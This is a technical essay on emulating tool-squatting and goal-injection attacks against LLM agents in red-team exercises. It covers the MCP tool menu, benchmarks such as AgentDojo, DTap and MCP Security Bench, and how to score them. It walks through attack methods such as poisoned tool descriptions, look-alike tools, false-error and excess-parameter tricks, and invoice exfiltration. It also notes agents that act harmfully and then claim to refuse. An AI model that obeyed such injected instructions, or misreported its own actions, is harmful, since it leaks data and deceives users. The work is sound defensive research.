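# Emulating Tool-Squatting and Goal-Injection Attacks on LLM Agents in Red-Team Exercises

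## Agents, tools and the two attacks

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a web search, a mailbox or a company database, and reading what they return. Red teams attack a system with its owner's permission to find out how it fails. Two attacks they use on agents are tool squatting and goal injection. In tool squatting, an attacker registers or describes a tool deceptively so that agents trust it or choose it. In goal injection, an attacker places instructions in content the agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent pursues the attacker's objective instead of, or as well as, the user's.

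The terms for these attacks are recent and not yet settled. Goal injection is a type of prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Other writers call goal injection agent hijacking, goal hijack or indirect prompt injection ("indirect" because the attacker leaves text for the agent to find rather than addressing it). The term tool squatting comes from domain squatting, the registration of misleading web addresses.

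### How an agent works

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, give a compact description of the loop. An agent starts with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a request from the user and a menu of tools. It then acts in turns. At each turn the model either writes a final answer or calls a tool, and the tool changes something in the outside world and returns a result, which the literature calls an observation. Before the next turn, the software around the model assembles everything so far into one text, the context. If $p$ is the system prompt, $T$ the tool menu, $u$ the user's request, and $a$ and $o$ the successive actions and observations, then the model's input before turn $j$ is

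$$c_j = (p,\ T,\ u,\ a_1, o_1,\ \dots,\ a_{j-1}, o_{j-1}).$$

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice. The agent searches the mailbox, receives the invoice as an observation, calls a payment tool with the amount and the account number, receives a confirmation, and reports back. The model produces only text, and the surrounding software turns some of that text into tool calls that run with real permissions.

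Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools that servers offer. According to the protocol's specification, *Tools* (2026), the agent's client software asks a server for its list of tools, and the server replies with a definition of each. A definition contains the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the parameters it expects, along with some optional fields. The specification's example is a weather tool with a one-line description and a single parameter, the location. The client then puts these descriptions into the model's context and executes whatever calls the model selects, according to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a security census of MCP servers.

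This metadata is nearly all the information the model has about a tool. It does not see the tool's code or who wrote it, and the standard gives it little help. Tool names need only be unique within one server, so two servers can each offer a tool called "search", and the specification warns that servers' own names may collide too. The list of tools may change over time. Optional annotations can describe how a tool behaves, but clients must treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server, and most tools lack some or all of them. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from a registry of 24,135 and found an omission rate of 58.8%. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse any tool call.

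### One context for instructions and data

Everything in $c_j$ reaches the model as a single run of text, and the model has to infer from that text which parts are instructions and which are material to work on. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers largely solved that problem with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never treats user input as a command. Language models offer no equivalent guarantee, because they only predict the next token (a word or fragment of one) from all the text so far. He calls them "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning that they have privileges an outsider can manipulate them into misusing.

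Developers use special markers to label text in the context as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and train the model to give these sources different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these labels affect a model's internal processing. They trained simple classifiers on the model's activations, using identical passages under different labels so that only the label varied. When they applied the classifiers to text written like a user's but labelled as tool output, it still registered mostly as user text. This role confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's objective) rose from 2% where measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

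Training a model never to obey anything a tool returns would break the agent. Dhouib and colleagues point out that tool results often contain instructions the agent has to follow, such as a message telling it to enter a code that has just arrived in the user's inbox. They found that models trained with earlier defences sometimes stopped at such a step and asked the user for the code, although the user had told them to finish the job alone. Their own training method avoids much of this. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, it cut attack success against a version of Google's Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0% and lowered ordinary performance by one percentage point. But the attacks were static, meaning that nobody had designed them against the defended model. The result shows that training can make a model much harder to redirect with known attacks, which is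 compatible with David C's view that no firm boundary exists underneath.

Even a perfect boundary would not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that hostile data can corrupt an agent's work through the arguments the agent passes to tools, even if the agent follows no foreign instruction. In the invoice example, a forged account number is enough to do this.

Dhouib and colleagues treat observations as the only part of the context from outside the agent's trust boundary. That assumption is fair if the agent's developer wrote every tool, but it fails if the agent is connected to other people's MCP servers, because the menu $T$ then comes from outside as well.

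### Squatting the tool, redirecting the goal

Tool squatting is an attack on $T$. *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (Narajala, Huang and Habler, 2025) defines it as the "deceptive registration or representation of a tool, capability, or resource" in order to mislead agents or exploit the way they discover tools. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, likens the attack to typosquatting, the registration of misspelt web addresses. It attributes the attack to purely semantic selection, in which the model picks the tool whose name and description it finds most relevant. "Purely" slightly overstates this, because someone has to connect the agent to the hostile server first, and a client can add server prefixes to names or ask the user to confirm. Among the tools that the client presents, though, the model's choice depends mostly on wording.

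In the basic form of tool squatting, the agent's goal stays intact, but the agent calls a tool that the attacker controls. For example, a user asks for a security scan of some code, and the agent finds and calls the attacker's scanner. The attacker receives whatever the agent passes to the scanner and chooses what the scanner returns. A reviewer who reads the trace (the record of tool calls, their arguments and their results) may see a sensible sequence of steps, and will find the fault only by checking who runs the server that responded.

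Goal injection is usually an attack on one of the observations $o$. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, describes it as the insertion of malicious instructions into data that an agent may take in, causing the agent to take unintended, harmful actions. In AgentDojo's terms, the user task is what the legitimate user asked for, and the injection task is what the attacker wants done. Every tool may be genuine and every server the right one, but the agent's actions in the trace serve the wrong purpose. For example, an agent that was asked to summarise a thread begins to send attachments to a stranger.

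To do damage with such an attack, the attacker needs what OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls a source and a sink. The source is a way to influence the agent, and the sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. OpenAI also reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering more than direct commands to ignore earlier instructions. Filters that look for suspicious phrases usually miss these attacks.

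The evidence that either attack occurs outside the laboratory is uneven. For goal injection, OpenAI describes attacks that it sees against its own products. For squatting, Afsar's random sample of 400 servers provides a first, narrow check. He compared tool descriptions across servers and found that 2.8% were near-duplicates, all of them within single servers. He found none between different authors at any threshold he tried. This is evidence against mass copying of tool descriptions in the registry he sampled, but it does not rule out squatting. A sample of this size can easily miss a rare impostor, and the comparison would not detect one that imitates a name but uses a newly worded description.

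The two attacks overlap when a tool's description contains instructions for the agent. Security writers call this tool poisoning, and Microsoft (2025) classes it as a kind of indirect prompt injection. The company's incident-response team later described an example in which a finance department's agent answers questions about suppliers and uses an outside server to check their bank details. After the department approves the server, which is harmless at the time, a developer changes the tool's description but not its name or visible summary. The new description tells the agent to collect recent unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to each bank-detail check, supposedly to prevent fraud. When an analyst asks a routine question, the answer looks normal, but the agent sends the invoice summary outside the company. Microsoft presents this as a pattern and names no victim, so the example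 shows how the attack would work but not how often it happens.

The finance case meets both definitions above because someone has misrepresented a tool and the misrepresentation changes the agent's goal. An instruction in $T$ is present from the first turn of every session that loads the tool, even if the agent never calls it, whereas an instruction in an email affects only the sessions in which the agent reads that email.

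*MCP-DPT* (2026), another study of MCP threats, describes a second way of combining them, called tool squatting amplification. The agent calls a look-alike tool once (the squatting), and the result contains instructions that shape the agent's later reasoning and tool choices (the injection). A red team that records only "the agent was compromised" won't know which control failed, the one that admits tools or the one that limits what an agent does after reading hostile text.

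### Where the attacks sit in the OWASP list

Security teams often file such findings under the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community whose top-ten lists many companies use as a baseline. It released the list for agents in December 2025, with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners. Three of the ten categories matter most here, and *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links each to a real incident.

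- **ASI01, agent goal hijack**, covers the redirection of an agent's goals through injected instructions or poisoned content. The incident is EchoLeak, in which a hidden prompt in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data.
- **ASI02, tool misuse and exploitation**, covers legitimate tools that an agent uses harmfully. The example is Amazon Q, a coding assistant.
- **ASI04, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities**, covers compromised or impersonated tools, servers and registries. The example is an exploit involving the MCP server of GitHub, the code-hosting service.

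Goal injection falls under ASI01 and tool squatting under ASI04, while ASI02 often describes what happens next, but the categories overlap. Microsoft files its finance example under ASI02 and ASI04 and leaves out ASI01, although the poisoned description plainly redirects the agent. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, illustrates the supply-chain category with a GitHub tool whose output suggests follow-up actions that the agent then carries out, which is goal injection by the definition used here. The categories are useful for checking a test plan for large gaps, but incident counts per category depend heavily on who classifies the incidents.

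### Three activities called red teaming

A deployed agent has several layers that can stop an attack. The model may refuse to act on it. The agent software may block the call through permissions, filters or a confirmation prompt. An automated or human monitor may notice signs of compromise in the inputs or the trace. Responders may contain the damage, for instance by revoking credentials. People use "red teaming" for three activities that differ in how many of these layers they reach.

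A benchmark run puts a model through a fixed set of simulated scenarios and counts how often the injection task succeeds. It mainly tests the model, together with whatever agent software the benchmark wraps around it. Developers can run the same scenarios on two models and compare the results, but fixed attacks become outdated. CAISI ran AgentDojo on an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the user tasks to develop new attacks against that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held out for testing. The new attacks made the test much harder, but it still took place in a simulation with no defenders.

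In a public attack competition, an organiser opens a target to outsiders and rewards those who reach a stated objective. The advantage is that many strangers will try things that a small team would not. A contest on a bare model tests only the model, while one on a full product with its filters switched on also tests the agent software and perhaps an automated monitor. These contests seldom involve responders, and they are a poor test of false alarms because almost every participant is an attacker. OWASP's FinBot, a capture-the-flag application (a security game in which players break into a practice target), offers similar practice in a controlled setting.

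An exercise against a live organisation targets the last two layers. The red team attacks an agent that employees use, with its real permissions and logging, while the organisation's defenders do their normal work. The payments company Block ran one such exercise, Operation Pale Fire, against its own agent. These exercises are expensive and yield few attempts, so they are a bad way to estimate an attack success rate, but they can answer questions that the other two leave open, such as whether defenders would notice an attack in time. In Microsoft's finance example, every action is within the agent's normal behaviour, and a default configuration may raise no alert. David C advises organisations to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, and to watch for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. Whether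 anyone at a given company would look at those logs in time depends on its staff and settings, which a score for the model doesn't measure.

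## Building a scenario and deciding what counts as success

CAISI's tests on AgentDojo showed that a stronger attack can greatly change a single model's score. Other choices can also have a large effect. Before running an agent, the testers fix a scenario: the user task, the injection task, what the attacker controls and knows, where the hostile material enters, which tools the agent has, and what counts as a successful attack.

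### The parts of a scenario

Many later tests are modeled on AgentDojo or designed in reaction to it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four simulated environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. Each environment has a state, meaning the emails, calendar entries, files or balances it currently holds, and tools that read or change that state. The four environments have 74 tools in total. The dummy data were written partly by hand and partly by language models, whose output the researchers inspected.

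A user task consists of an instruction and a piece of code that checks whether the agent carried it out. An injection task consists of an attacker's goal and code that checks whether the agent met it. The researchers paired every user task with every injection task in the same environment, which gives, for the workspace, Slack, travel and banking in that order,

$$40\times 6 + 21\times 5 + 20\times 7 + 16\times 9 = 629$$

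security cases. By June 2026 the benchmark offered over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The original total sounds more varied than it is. It contains 27 attacker goals, each repeated across 16 to 40 user tasks, so a model that resists one particular goal gains on many cases at once.

Testers put the hostile text into placeholders in content that an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, so testers can choose a placeholder that the agent will read. *MetaPI* (2026), which builds injection tests from existing agent benchmarks, similarly confines the attacker to third-party text, such as messages, product listings, reviews and code comments.

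The share of the agent's reading material that the attacker controls matters a good deal. Attacks on GPT-4o in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that this is because attackers there control much of what the tools return. The attacker's knowledge mattered less in their tests. An attack that correctly named the user and the model succeeded in 47.7% of cases, against 45.8% for one that used no names, though getting the user's name wrong cut the rate to 23.2%. A test plan should still state what the red team knew, because a company worried about outsiders learns little from an attack that only an insider could write.

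The agent's tools limit how much damage an attack can do. In 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack, so removing all the others would not prevent it.

The system prompt is also part of the scenario, though testers can easily overlook it. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports trials on AgentDojo in which no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default prompt. In the traces, the agent often put off financial actions when details were incomplete. The researchers therefore switched to a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. The earlier success rate of zero partly reflected the agent's reluctance to act, and a customer who made the agent more independent would have lost that protection without noticing.

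Alongside the attack success rate, AgentDojo reports the share of user tasks the agent solves with no attack present and the share of security cases in which it solves the user task without hostile side effects. Testers can also give the agent the injection task openly, as if the user had asked for it. If the agent fails even then, a low attack success rate may only show that the agent can't do the task.

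### Separating the ways in

AgentDojo places its hostile text in tool outputs, so it covers goal injection but not hostile tool descriptions. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers both. The platform imitates more than 50 real services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, and gives agents access through copies of the services' MCP tools. Its benchmark has 6,682 tasks, of which 3,876 are attacks. The user is malicious in about half of the attacks. In the other 1,998, the user is honest and a third party attacks, which is the case relevant here.

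Each attack task has a configuration file with four parts. One describes the user task, and another describes the agent, including its system prompt and tools. A third specifies the malicious goal, the kind of attacker and the exact sequence of injections. The last lists what an automated red-teaming program may tamper with when it searches for an attack. Chen and colleagues let the program alter only places that an outsider could reach, such as a comment on a public website but not a company's internal ticketing system. A separate script fills the environment with ordinary data before each run.

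The platform distinguishes injection through the environment (such as an email or calendar invitation), through tool descriptions, and through both. It also covers skills, which are stored instructions that an agent loads for particular tasks. The table gives attack success rates for three combinations of agent software and model.

| Agent software and model | Environment only | Tool descriptions only | Both |
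|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 19.7% | 31.4% | 32.1% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 22.2% | 41.7% | 53.5% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 26.7% | 63.4% | 65.0% |

A single average would hide the pattern in the bottom row. The Gemini agent is far more likely to follow instructions in a tool description than in an email, and adding an email to a hostile description hardly changes the result. Its owner should start with the controls that decide which tools and descriptions reach the model. An agent with the opposite pattern would need to handle what its tools return more safely.

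The comparison is only suggestive, because each attack task in the benchmark has its own malicious goal, so the columns differ in goals as well as routes. With two other agents, success was lower for both routes together than for tool descriptions alone. It fell from 63.8% to 39.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro running in the OpenClaw agent software, and from 56.2% to 21.7% with GPT-OSS-120B in OpenAI's software. Gaining a second route does not make an attacker weaker, since he can ignore it, so the combined tasks were probably harder, or their attacks carried over less well from the GPT-5.1 agent on which Chen and colleagues had developed them.

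To locate a weakness, a red team should therefore send the same injection task through each route, keeping the user task and everything else the same. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) partly follows this approach. It runs 13 models through the same four AgentDojo environments on two attack surfaces, with identical scoring rules, to see whether comparisons between models hold when the surface changes.

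Testing the same model in different agent software is just as informative. Third-party attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's agent software and 35.6% of the time in OpenClaw. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the difference in robustness between agents to this software, which a company can often change more easily than the model.

### Keeping the harm simulated

A successful attack in a test must be real enough to measure but must not hurt anyone, so testers usually isolate the whole environment. In DTap, the copied tools connect only to sandboxed services, where the researchers can observe and reverse every action. Money moves between fake accounts, and emails go to fake inboxes.

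Isolation between runs also matters. If a message from one run is still in the outbox when the next begins, the scoring code may count it twice. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) avoids this by creating a new container (a disposable, sealed-off copy of the system) for each of its 1,200 runs.

To test for data theft, testers plant a marker value (also called a canary or honeytoken), a unique string that looks like a secret but unlocks nothing. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave an agent such a string and a mock tool for posting data to the web, which recorded its arguments but never opened a network connection. The user task gave the agent no reason to send the string anywhere, so its appearance in an outgoing call was unambiguous evidence of a leak. They point out that real cases are often harder, because a real credential may have to go to one server and no other. In those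 cases, testers have to check the destination as well as the value.

Marker values also let testers assess a live agent. Dreadnode's *Honeytoken Probing (RCE & Data Exfil)*, a security vendor's guide to proving data leaks and remote code execution (RCE), describes two arrangements. In one, the tester has only the agent's web address and an access key, supplies the marker during the interaction and checks whether it reaches a server the tester runs. In the other, the customer plants a decoy among its own secrets and gives the tester only a fingerprint, which is enough to recognise the decoy but not to reconstruct it. The software keeps a register of markers and will not close an assessment while any marker is still active.

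A marker supplied by the tester shows that the agent will send data to an outsider, but not that it can reach the company's secrets. A planted decoy tests both. Finding the marker in the arguments of a tool call proves that the agent tried to send it, while finding it at the tester's server proves that the data left. If the marker turns up nowhere, the agent may still have leaked something else, or a paraphrase of what it read. Markers are also of little use when the attacker wants an action, such as cancelling a booking, rather than data.

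### What to record

The most detailed public checklist is the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (lead author Huang, 2025), produced by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, with OWASP's AI Exchange. It divides an exercise into preparation, execution, analysis and reporting. During preparation, testers define scenarios and set up protected environments. During execution, they work step by step, record observations as they occur, and capture logs and metrics. Afterwards, they assess each weakness's possible impact, rank the weaknesses by severity, and report on each test with proposed remedies.

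The guide says logs should record the time of every agent action, role change and permission change, and both the time and source of every change to the agent's goals. A reader should be able to trace an agent's action forward to what the tool then did in another system, and back to the person or service responsible. Testers should also record whether each alert arrived and how long it took.

Huang also suggests four measurements for testers to agree on:

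- the time taken to detect and block unauthorised access attempts
- successful exploits as a percentage of all attempts
- the time taken to contain a weakness once someone has identified it
- the number of malicious actions that nobody detected

These four measures are sensible, and three of them concern the defenders, whom most benchmarks leave out. But none of them counts false alarms, although the guide elsewhere tells testers to check for them. They also don't show whether the agent saw the hostile material when an attempt failed.

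The guide has less detail on how to make a result repeatable, but *MetaPI* is a useful supplement. It files each result under a key computed from the attack (its position, goal, wording and encoding), the defence, every model that could affect the outcome, the system prompt, the maximum number of steps and several other settings. If any of these changes, the result gets a new key, so nobody can mistake it for a repetition of the old test.

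### Three ways of scoring

The attack success rate is the fraction of attempts that reached the attacker's objective. The difficulty is deciding which attempts count as successes. Testers can check the final state of the environment, match the agent's tool calls against the ones the attacker wanted, or ask a language model to judge the trace.

**Checking the final state.** After the run, code checks the state of the environment, such as whether the money has arrived, and ignores what the agent said about its actions. For an unauthorised payment, one of DTap's checks requires the right recipient, the exact amount and a completed transfer. Chen and colleagues criticise AgentDojo for relying on the agent's outputs and intermediate steps, but Debenedetti and colleagues describe AgentDojo as checking the environment's state too, so DTap and AgentDojo are more alike than the criticism suggests.

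State checks typically err by missing attacks that nearly worked. *Render Before Reading* notes that a transfer to the wrong account fails AgentDojo's strict test even though the agent tried to do what the attacker asked. One of AgentDojo's travel tasks required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal information to the attacker. Its success rate against GPT-4o was 0%, although the agent often did one of the two. A security team that saw only that rate would conclude that the agent was safe from the attack. DTap's checks avoid this by recording partial success separately.

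State checks can also overcount successes, if the attacker's goal is sometimes met without an attack. In *LongPIBench* (2026), one model met the attacker's goal in a paper-review task 3% of the time even when there was no attack. Rahman and Kim deal with this by running each scenario twice, with and without the hostile content, and counting a success only if the agent leaks the secret in the hostile run but keeps it in the clean one.

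Testers can score an attack by searching the trace for the tool call the attacker wanted. This includes attempts that a permission check later blocked, so it is a better measure of the model's own behaviour. It tends to overcount, because a call with the wrong arguments, or one that the server rejected, may have done no harm. *Render Before Reading* reports both a strict count and a relaxed one that includes such calls. The difference shows how many attacks produced the call but failed because its arguments were wrong or the server rejected it.

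Checking only tool names can also miss an attack. In the invoice example, a forged account number sends money to the attacker through the same tool the user expected the agent to use. Dreadnode's *Agentic Red Teaming Overview* uses both the tool that ran and its arguments as evidence. For tool squatting, the record must also include the server that answered, since two servers can offer tools with the same name.

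**Asking a model to judge.** A language model reads the trace and decides whether the attack succeeded. This suits goals that are hard to express in code, such as a summary that quietly favours one supplier. But the judge may give different verdicts on similar runs, and unlike the other methods, it is itself open to injection. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an injection good enough to take over the agent might take over the judge as well. The score would then be least reliable for the most effective attacks. *MetaPI* instructs its model judge to report a success only if the trace clearly shows the agent departing from the user's task in the specified way. This reduces false successes but probably causes the judge to miss some subtle real ones.

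People can read the traces instead. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* reviewed all 1,200 transcripts by hand and counted an attack only if the agent completed it end to end. Few teams could do this for a benchmark as large as DTap's.

The judge needs to see the agent's tool calls as well as its final answer. Chen and colleagues found that agents built on OpenAI's and Google's software often carried out a harmful action and then replied with a refusal. A judge that read only the refusal would record a successful defence. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) reports that PyRIT, a popular Microsoft toolkit that automates hostile prompts and scores the replies, does not observe tool calls. The Alliance's follow-up article, *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), recommends comparing what the agent said with a separate record of what it did.

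The choice of goal can matter as much as the method of scoring. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks with attacks that adapted to the agent. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the attacks succeeded on 40.57% of tasks where the goal was to change the agent's answer and 7.90% where the goal was to change something in an application. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81.43% and 28.52%. Each model's overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many goals of each kind the tester included.

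The denominator also needs care. *BrowseSafe++* allowed up to 64 attempts per task and counted the task as lost if any of them worked. AgentDojo sometimes reports a similar rate, counting a case if any attack from a collection succeeds. These rates describe a persistent attacker, so they aren't comparable with rates per single attempt.

### Where the attack stopped

Even a carefully defined rate is one number for a process with several steps. The following example is invented, and so are all its counts. A museum uses an agent to summarise visitors' comment cards. A red team works on a simulated copy of the system and plants an instruction in one card. The user task is to summarise the week's comments. The injection task is to send a marker value, stored in an otherwise empty file, to a test mailbox inside the simulation. For each run, the team records five things:

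1. **Exposed:** the agent opened the planted card.
2. **Instruction followed:** it opened the marker file, which the user task gave it no reason to do.
3. **Action attempted:** it called the mail tool with the marker in the message.
4. **Action completed:** the message arrived in the test mailbox.
5. **Defender alerted:** the person on duty received an alert about the run.

For tool squatting, exposure would mean that the look-alike tool was in the agent's list of available tools, and the second stage would be the agent selecting it. The attempt would be a call that included the marker, and completion would be the marker reaching the red team's server.

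Suppose the team tests three versions of the agent, with 200 runs each.

| Invented counts | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack runs | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Exposed | 40 | 200 | 200 |
| Instruction followed | 30 | 160 | 24 |
| Action attempted | 25 | 150 | 22 |
| Action completed | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Defender alerted | 20 | 130 | 0 |

All three have an attack success rate of 10%. Version A read only a sample of the cards and usually missed the planted one. When it opened that card, the attack succeeded half the time, so an attacker who planted more cards would do much better. *MetaPI* reports two rates to show this difference. Its net rate includes every attack in the denominator, and its effective rate excludes those that demonstrably never reached the agent. For version A, these would be 10% and 50%.

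Version B opens every card and usually obeys the planted one, but a restriction on outside recipients blocks 130 of its 150 attempts to send the marker. Relaxing that restriction could raise the success rate to 75%. Version C's model behaves best of the three, ignoring the instruction in 176 of 200 runs, but there are almost no safeguards beyond the model, and 20 of its 22 attempts to send the marker succeed. The museum should make the models in A and B more resistant, keep B's restriction, and add a similar one to C.

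The first four stages multiply. If $E$, $F$, $T$ and $C$ stand for exposed, followed, attempted and completed, then

$$P(C) = P(E)\times P(F\mid E)\times P(T\mid F)\times P(C\mid T),$$

where each factor is the share of runs that passed one stage among those that had passed the stage before. For version B this is $1 \times 0.80 \times 0.94 \times 0.13$, or about 10%. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) breaks down attacks on agents' stored memories in this way, into the rates at which the hostile memory is written, retrieved and used. The product is exact only if the testers measured every factor under the same conditions. A team that takes its exposure rate from one exercise and its completion rate from another has an estimate at best.

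Alerts can come at any stage, so they do not fit into the product. Their total can also mislead. Suppose all of version B's 130 alerts came from blocked messages, and all of version A's 20 came from messages that arrived. B's defenders would have received far more warnings, but none about the 20 markers that got out. A warning to the user is different from an alert to the defenders, and *I Think, Therefore I Attack* records separately whether the agent mentioned the suspicious content in its final answer. In the museum scenario, such a mention would reach the person who asked for the summary, who may not know to tell the security team.

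## Emulating a look-alike or malicious tool

To emulate tool squatting, a red team puts a deceptive tool in front of an agent and records whether the agent calls it, what the agent hands over and what damage follows. Narajala and colleagues, who defined the attack in April 2025, describe three ways such a tool can reach an agent. In false registration, a dishonest administrator adds a fake tool or server to the organisation's own catalogue. With an altered description, an insider changes the text that agents read about a genuine tool. With an impersonating server, an insider or outsider runs a server and passes it off as a well-known tool.

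Two scenarios illustrate the attack. In the first, an insider edits the description of an internal tool that aggregates sales data so that it presents an outside service as a routine backup. Agents that trust the description also send the sales figures to that service. In the second, a rogue administrator registers a server that poses as a code-security scanner and gives it access to every repository, where it plants backdoors. The second scenario is a straightforward case of tool squatting, while the first borders on goal injection.

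Narajala and colleagues propose a registry as the remedy. Administrators review and register every agent and tool, and agents can discover only what is in the registry. To use a tool, an agent first proves its identity. The registry then checks that the agent may use that tool, applies any further policy (such as a daily limit) and issues a short-lived credential that works only for that tool. Each tool also has a trust score based on how current its version is, whether its software dependencies have known vulnerabilities, and how reliably its vendor fixes them.

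The paper outlines an implementation but does not measure the effect of squatting or of the registry, and it lists simulated attacks as future work. The design should stop an outsider's impersonating server, because agents would never see it. It does much less against the rogue administrator in the paper's own scenario, since administrators approve registrations and the limitations section assumes a trustworthy one. Approval by two people, which the paper mentions as an option, would help. The trust score might also miss the fake scanner, because it mostly tracks poor maintenance, and a newly written malicious tool with up-to-date dependencies could score well.

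A registry can also fail when every administrator is honest. Signing a tool's releases proves who published them, but *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out that it does not guarantee anything about what the code does with the data it receives. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) considers a tool that is harmless when the organisation approves it and turns malicious in a later update, while its name, description and parameters stay the same. Comparing old and new descriptions would not reveal the change, and a model more resistant to hostile text would not help because no such text reaches it. A red team testing a registry should therefore include a tool that is harmless when reviewed and changes afterwards, to see whether anyone reviews the new version.

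False registration can also exploit agents' own mistakes. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) examined agents that recommend skills (stored instructions) that nobody has published. The invented names are predictable, with some recurring in up to 7.8 of ten attempts and different models inventing the same ones. In a test of seven configurations, an attacker who had registered the 500 most common names would have covered 57% of these recommendations. The researchers published a harmless skill under one such name, and an agent recommended it, then found and installed it when the researchers told it to. This shows that the whole attack path works, but not how many users would give that instruction.

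### What MCP Security Bench measured

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured several of these attacks in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*. They collected 304 working tools from 25 MCP servers and wrote 65 user tasks for them in ten settings, such as travel and academic search. They then made 405 attack tools by altering the names, descriptions, parameters or responses of these benign tools. The attacker's goals are six attack tasks, such as changing stored data. The combinations give 2,000 cases. The researchers run these through real MCP tools, then check the state of the workspace to see whether the attack worked.

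Three of the benchmark's categories concern which tool the agent calls:

- **Name collision:** the attack tool has a name very similar to a benign tool's.
- **Preference manipulation:** the attack tool takes over a benign tool's description and adds promotional language.
- **Tool transfer:** one tool's response sends the agent on to another tool, which carries out the attack.

None of these does damage by itself, so Zhang and colleagues paired each with an attack that does. In a false-error attack, the tool returns a fake error message with instructions that the agent supposedly has to follow to get its result. In an excess-parameter attack, the tool has a parameter for information it does not need, and the agent leaks that information by filling it in.

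Across ten models and twelve kinds of attack, the average success rate was 40.35%. The table gives some of the components.

| Attack | Average of ten models | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| False error alone | 39.21% | 1.31% | 64.92% |
| Excess parameter alone | 76.50% | 98.75% | 95.00% |
| Name collision with false error | 14.62% | 0.00% | 15.00% |
| Preference manipulation with false error | 30.38% | 1.25% | 50.00% |
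| Preference manipulation with excess parameter | 42.50% | 86.25% | 5.00% |
| Tool transfer with excess parameter | 53.75% | 75.00% | 93.75% |

It would be easy to conclude from the third row that agents are good at spotting copied names. But a paired attack succeeds only if the agent chooses the deceptive tool and then falls for the second trick:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{chosen}) \times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{chosen}).$$

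Against GPT-5, preference manipulation succeeded 1.25% of the time when paired with a false error and 86.25% when paired with an excess parameter. In the excess-parameter runs, information can leak only through the promoted tool, so GPT-5 must have called that tool at least 86.25% of the time. It probably called the tool about as often in the false-error runs and then ignored the fake message, as it nearly always does when the false error is used alone. The 1.25% therefore does not show that GPT-5 refused the deceptive tool. Its score of zero for name collision does not show this either, because Zhang and colleagues paired that trick only with the false error.

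Testers need to record which tool the agent called, because they can't reliably work it out from the combined score. For GPT-5, dividing 86.25% by 98.75% suggests that it chose the promoted tool 87% of the time, which predicts a success rate of 1.1% with the false error, close to the observed 1.25%. For GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation gives 5% from the excess-parameter runs and 77% from the false-error runs, although the promotional trick was identical. A possible reason is that an agent can see a tool's parameters before it chooses and may avoid a tool with an odd one, whereas a false error appears only after the call.

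Zhang and colleagues also wanted a measure that does not reward an agent for being useless. *Performance under attack* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes in the hostile environment, judged by whether it called the benign tools that the task requires. *Net resilient performance* combines this with the attack success rate:

$$\text{net resilient performance} = \text{performance under attack} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

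For GPT-5 this score is $84.33\% \times (1 - 0.3717)$, or about 53%, the highest of the ten models. The score is useful for a first comparison, but it can be the same for very different agents. An agent that completes half its tasks and never falls for an attack scores 50%, and so does one that completes every task and falls for half the attacks. Most banks would prefer one to the other. The score also can't be read as the share of runs in which the agent did its job safely, because task completion and attack success may be linked. For example, an agent that gives up early completes neither the user's task nor the attacker's.

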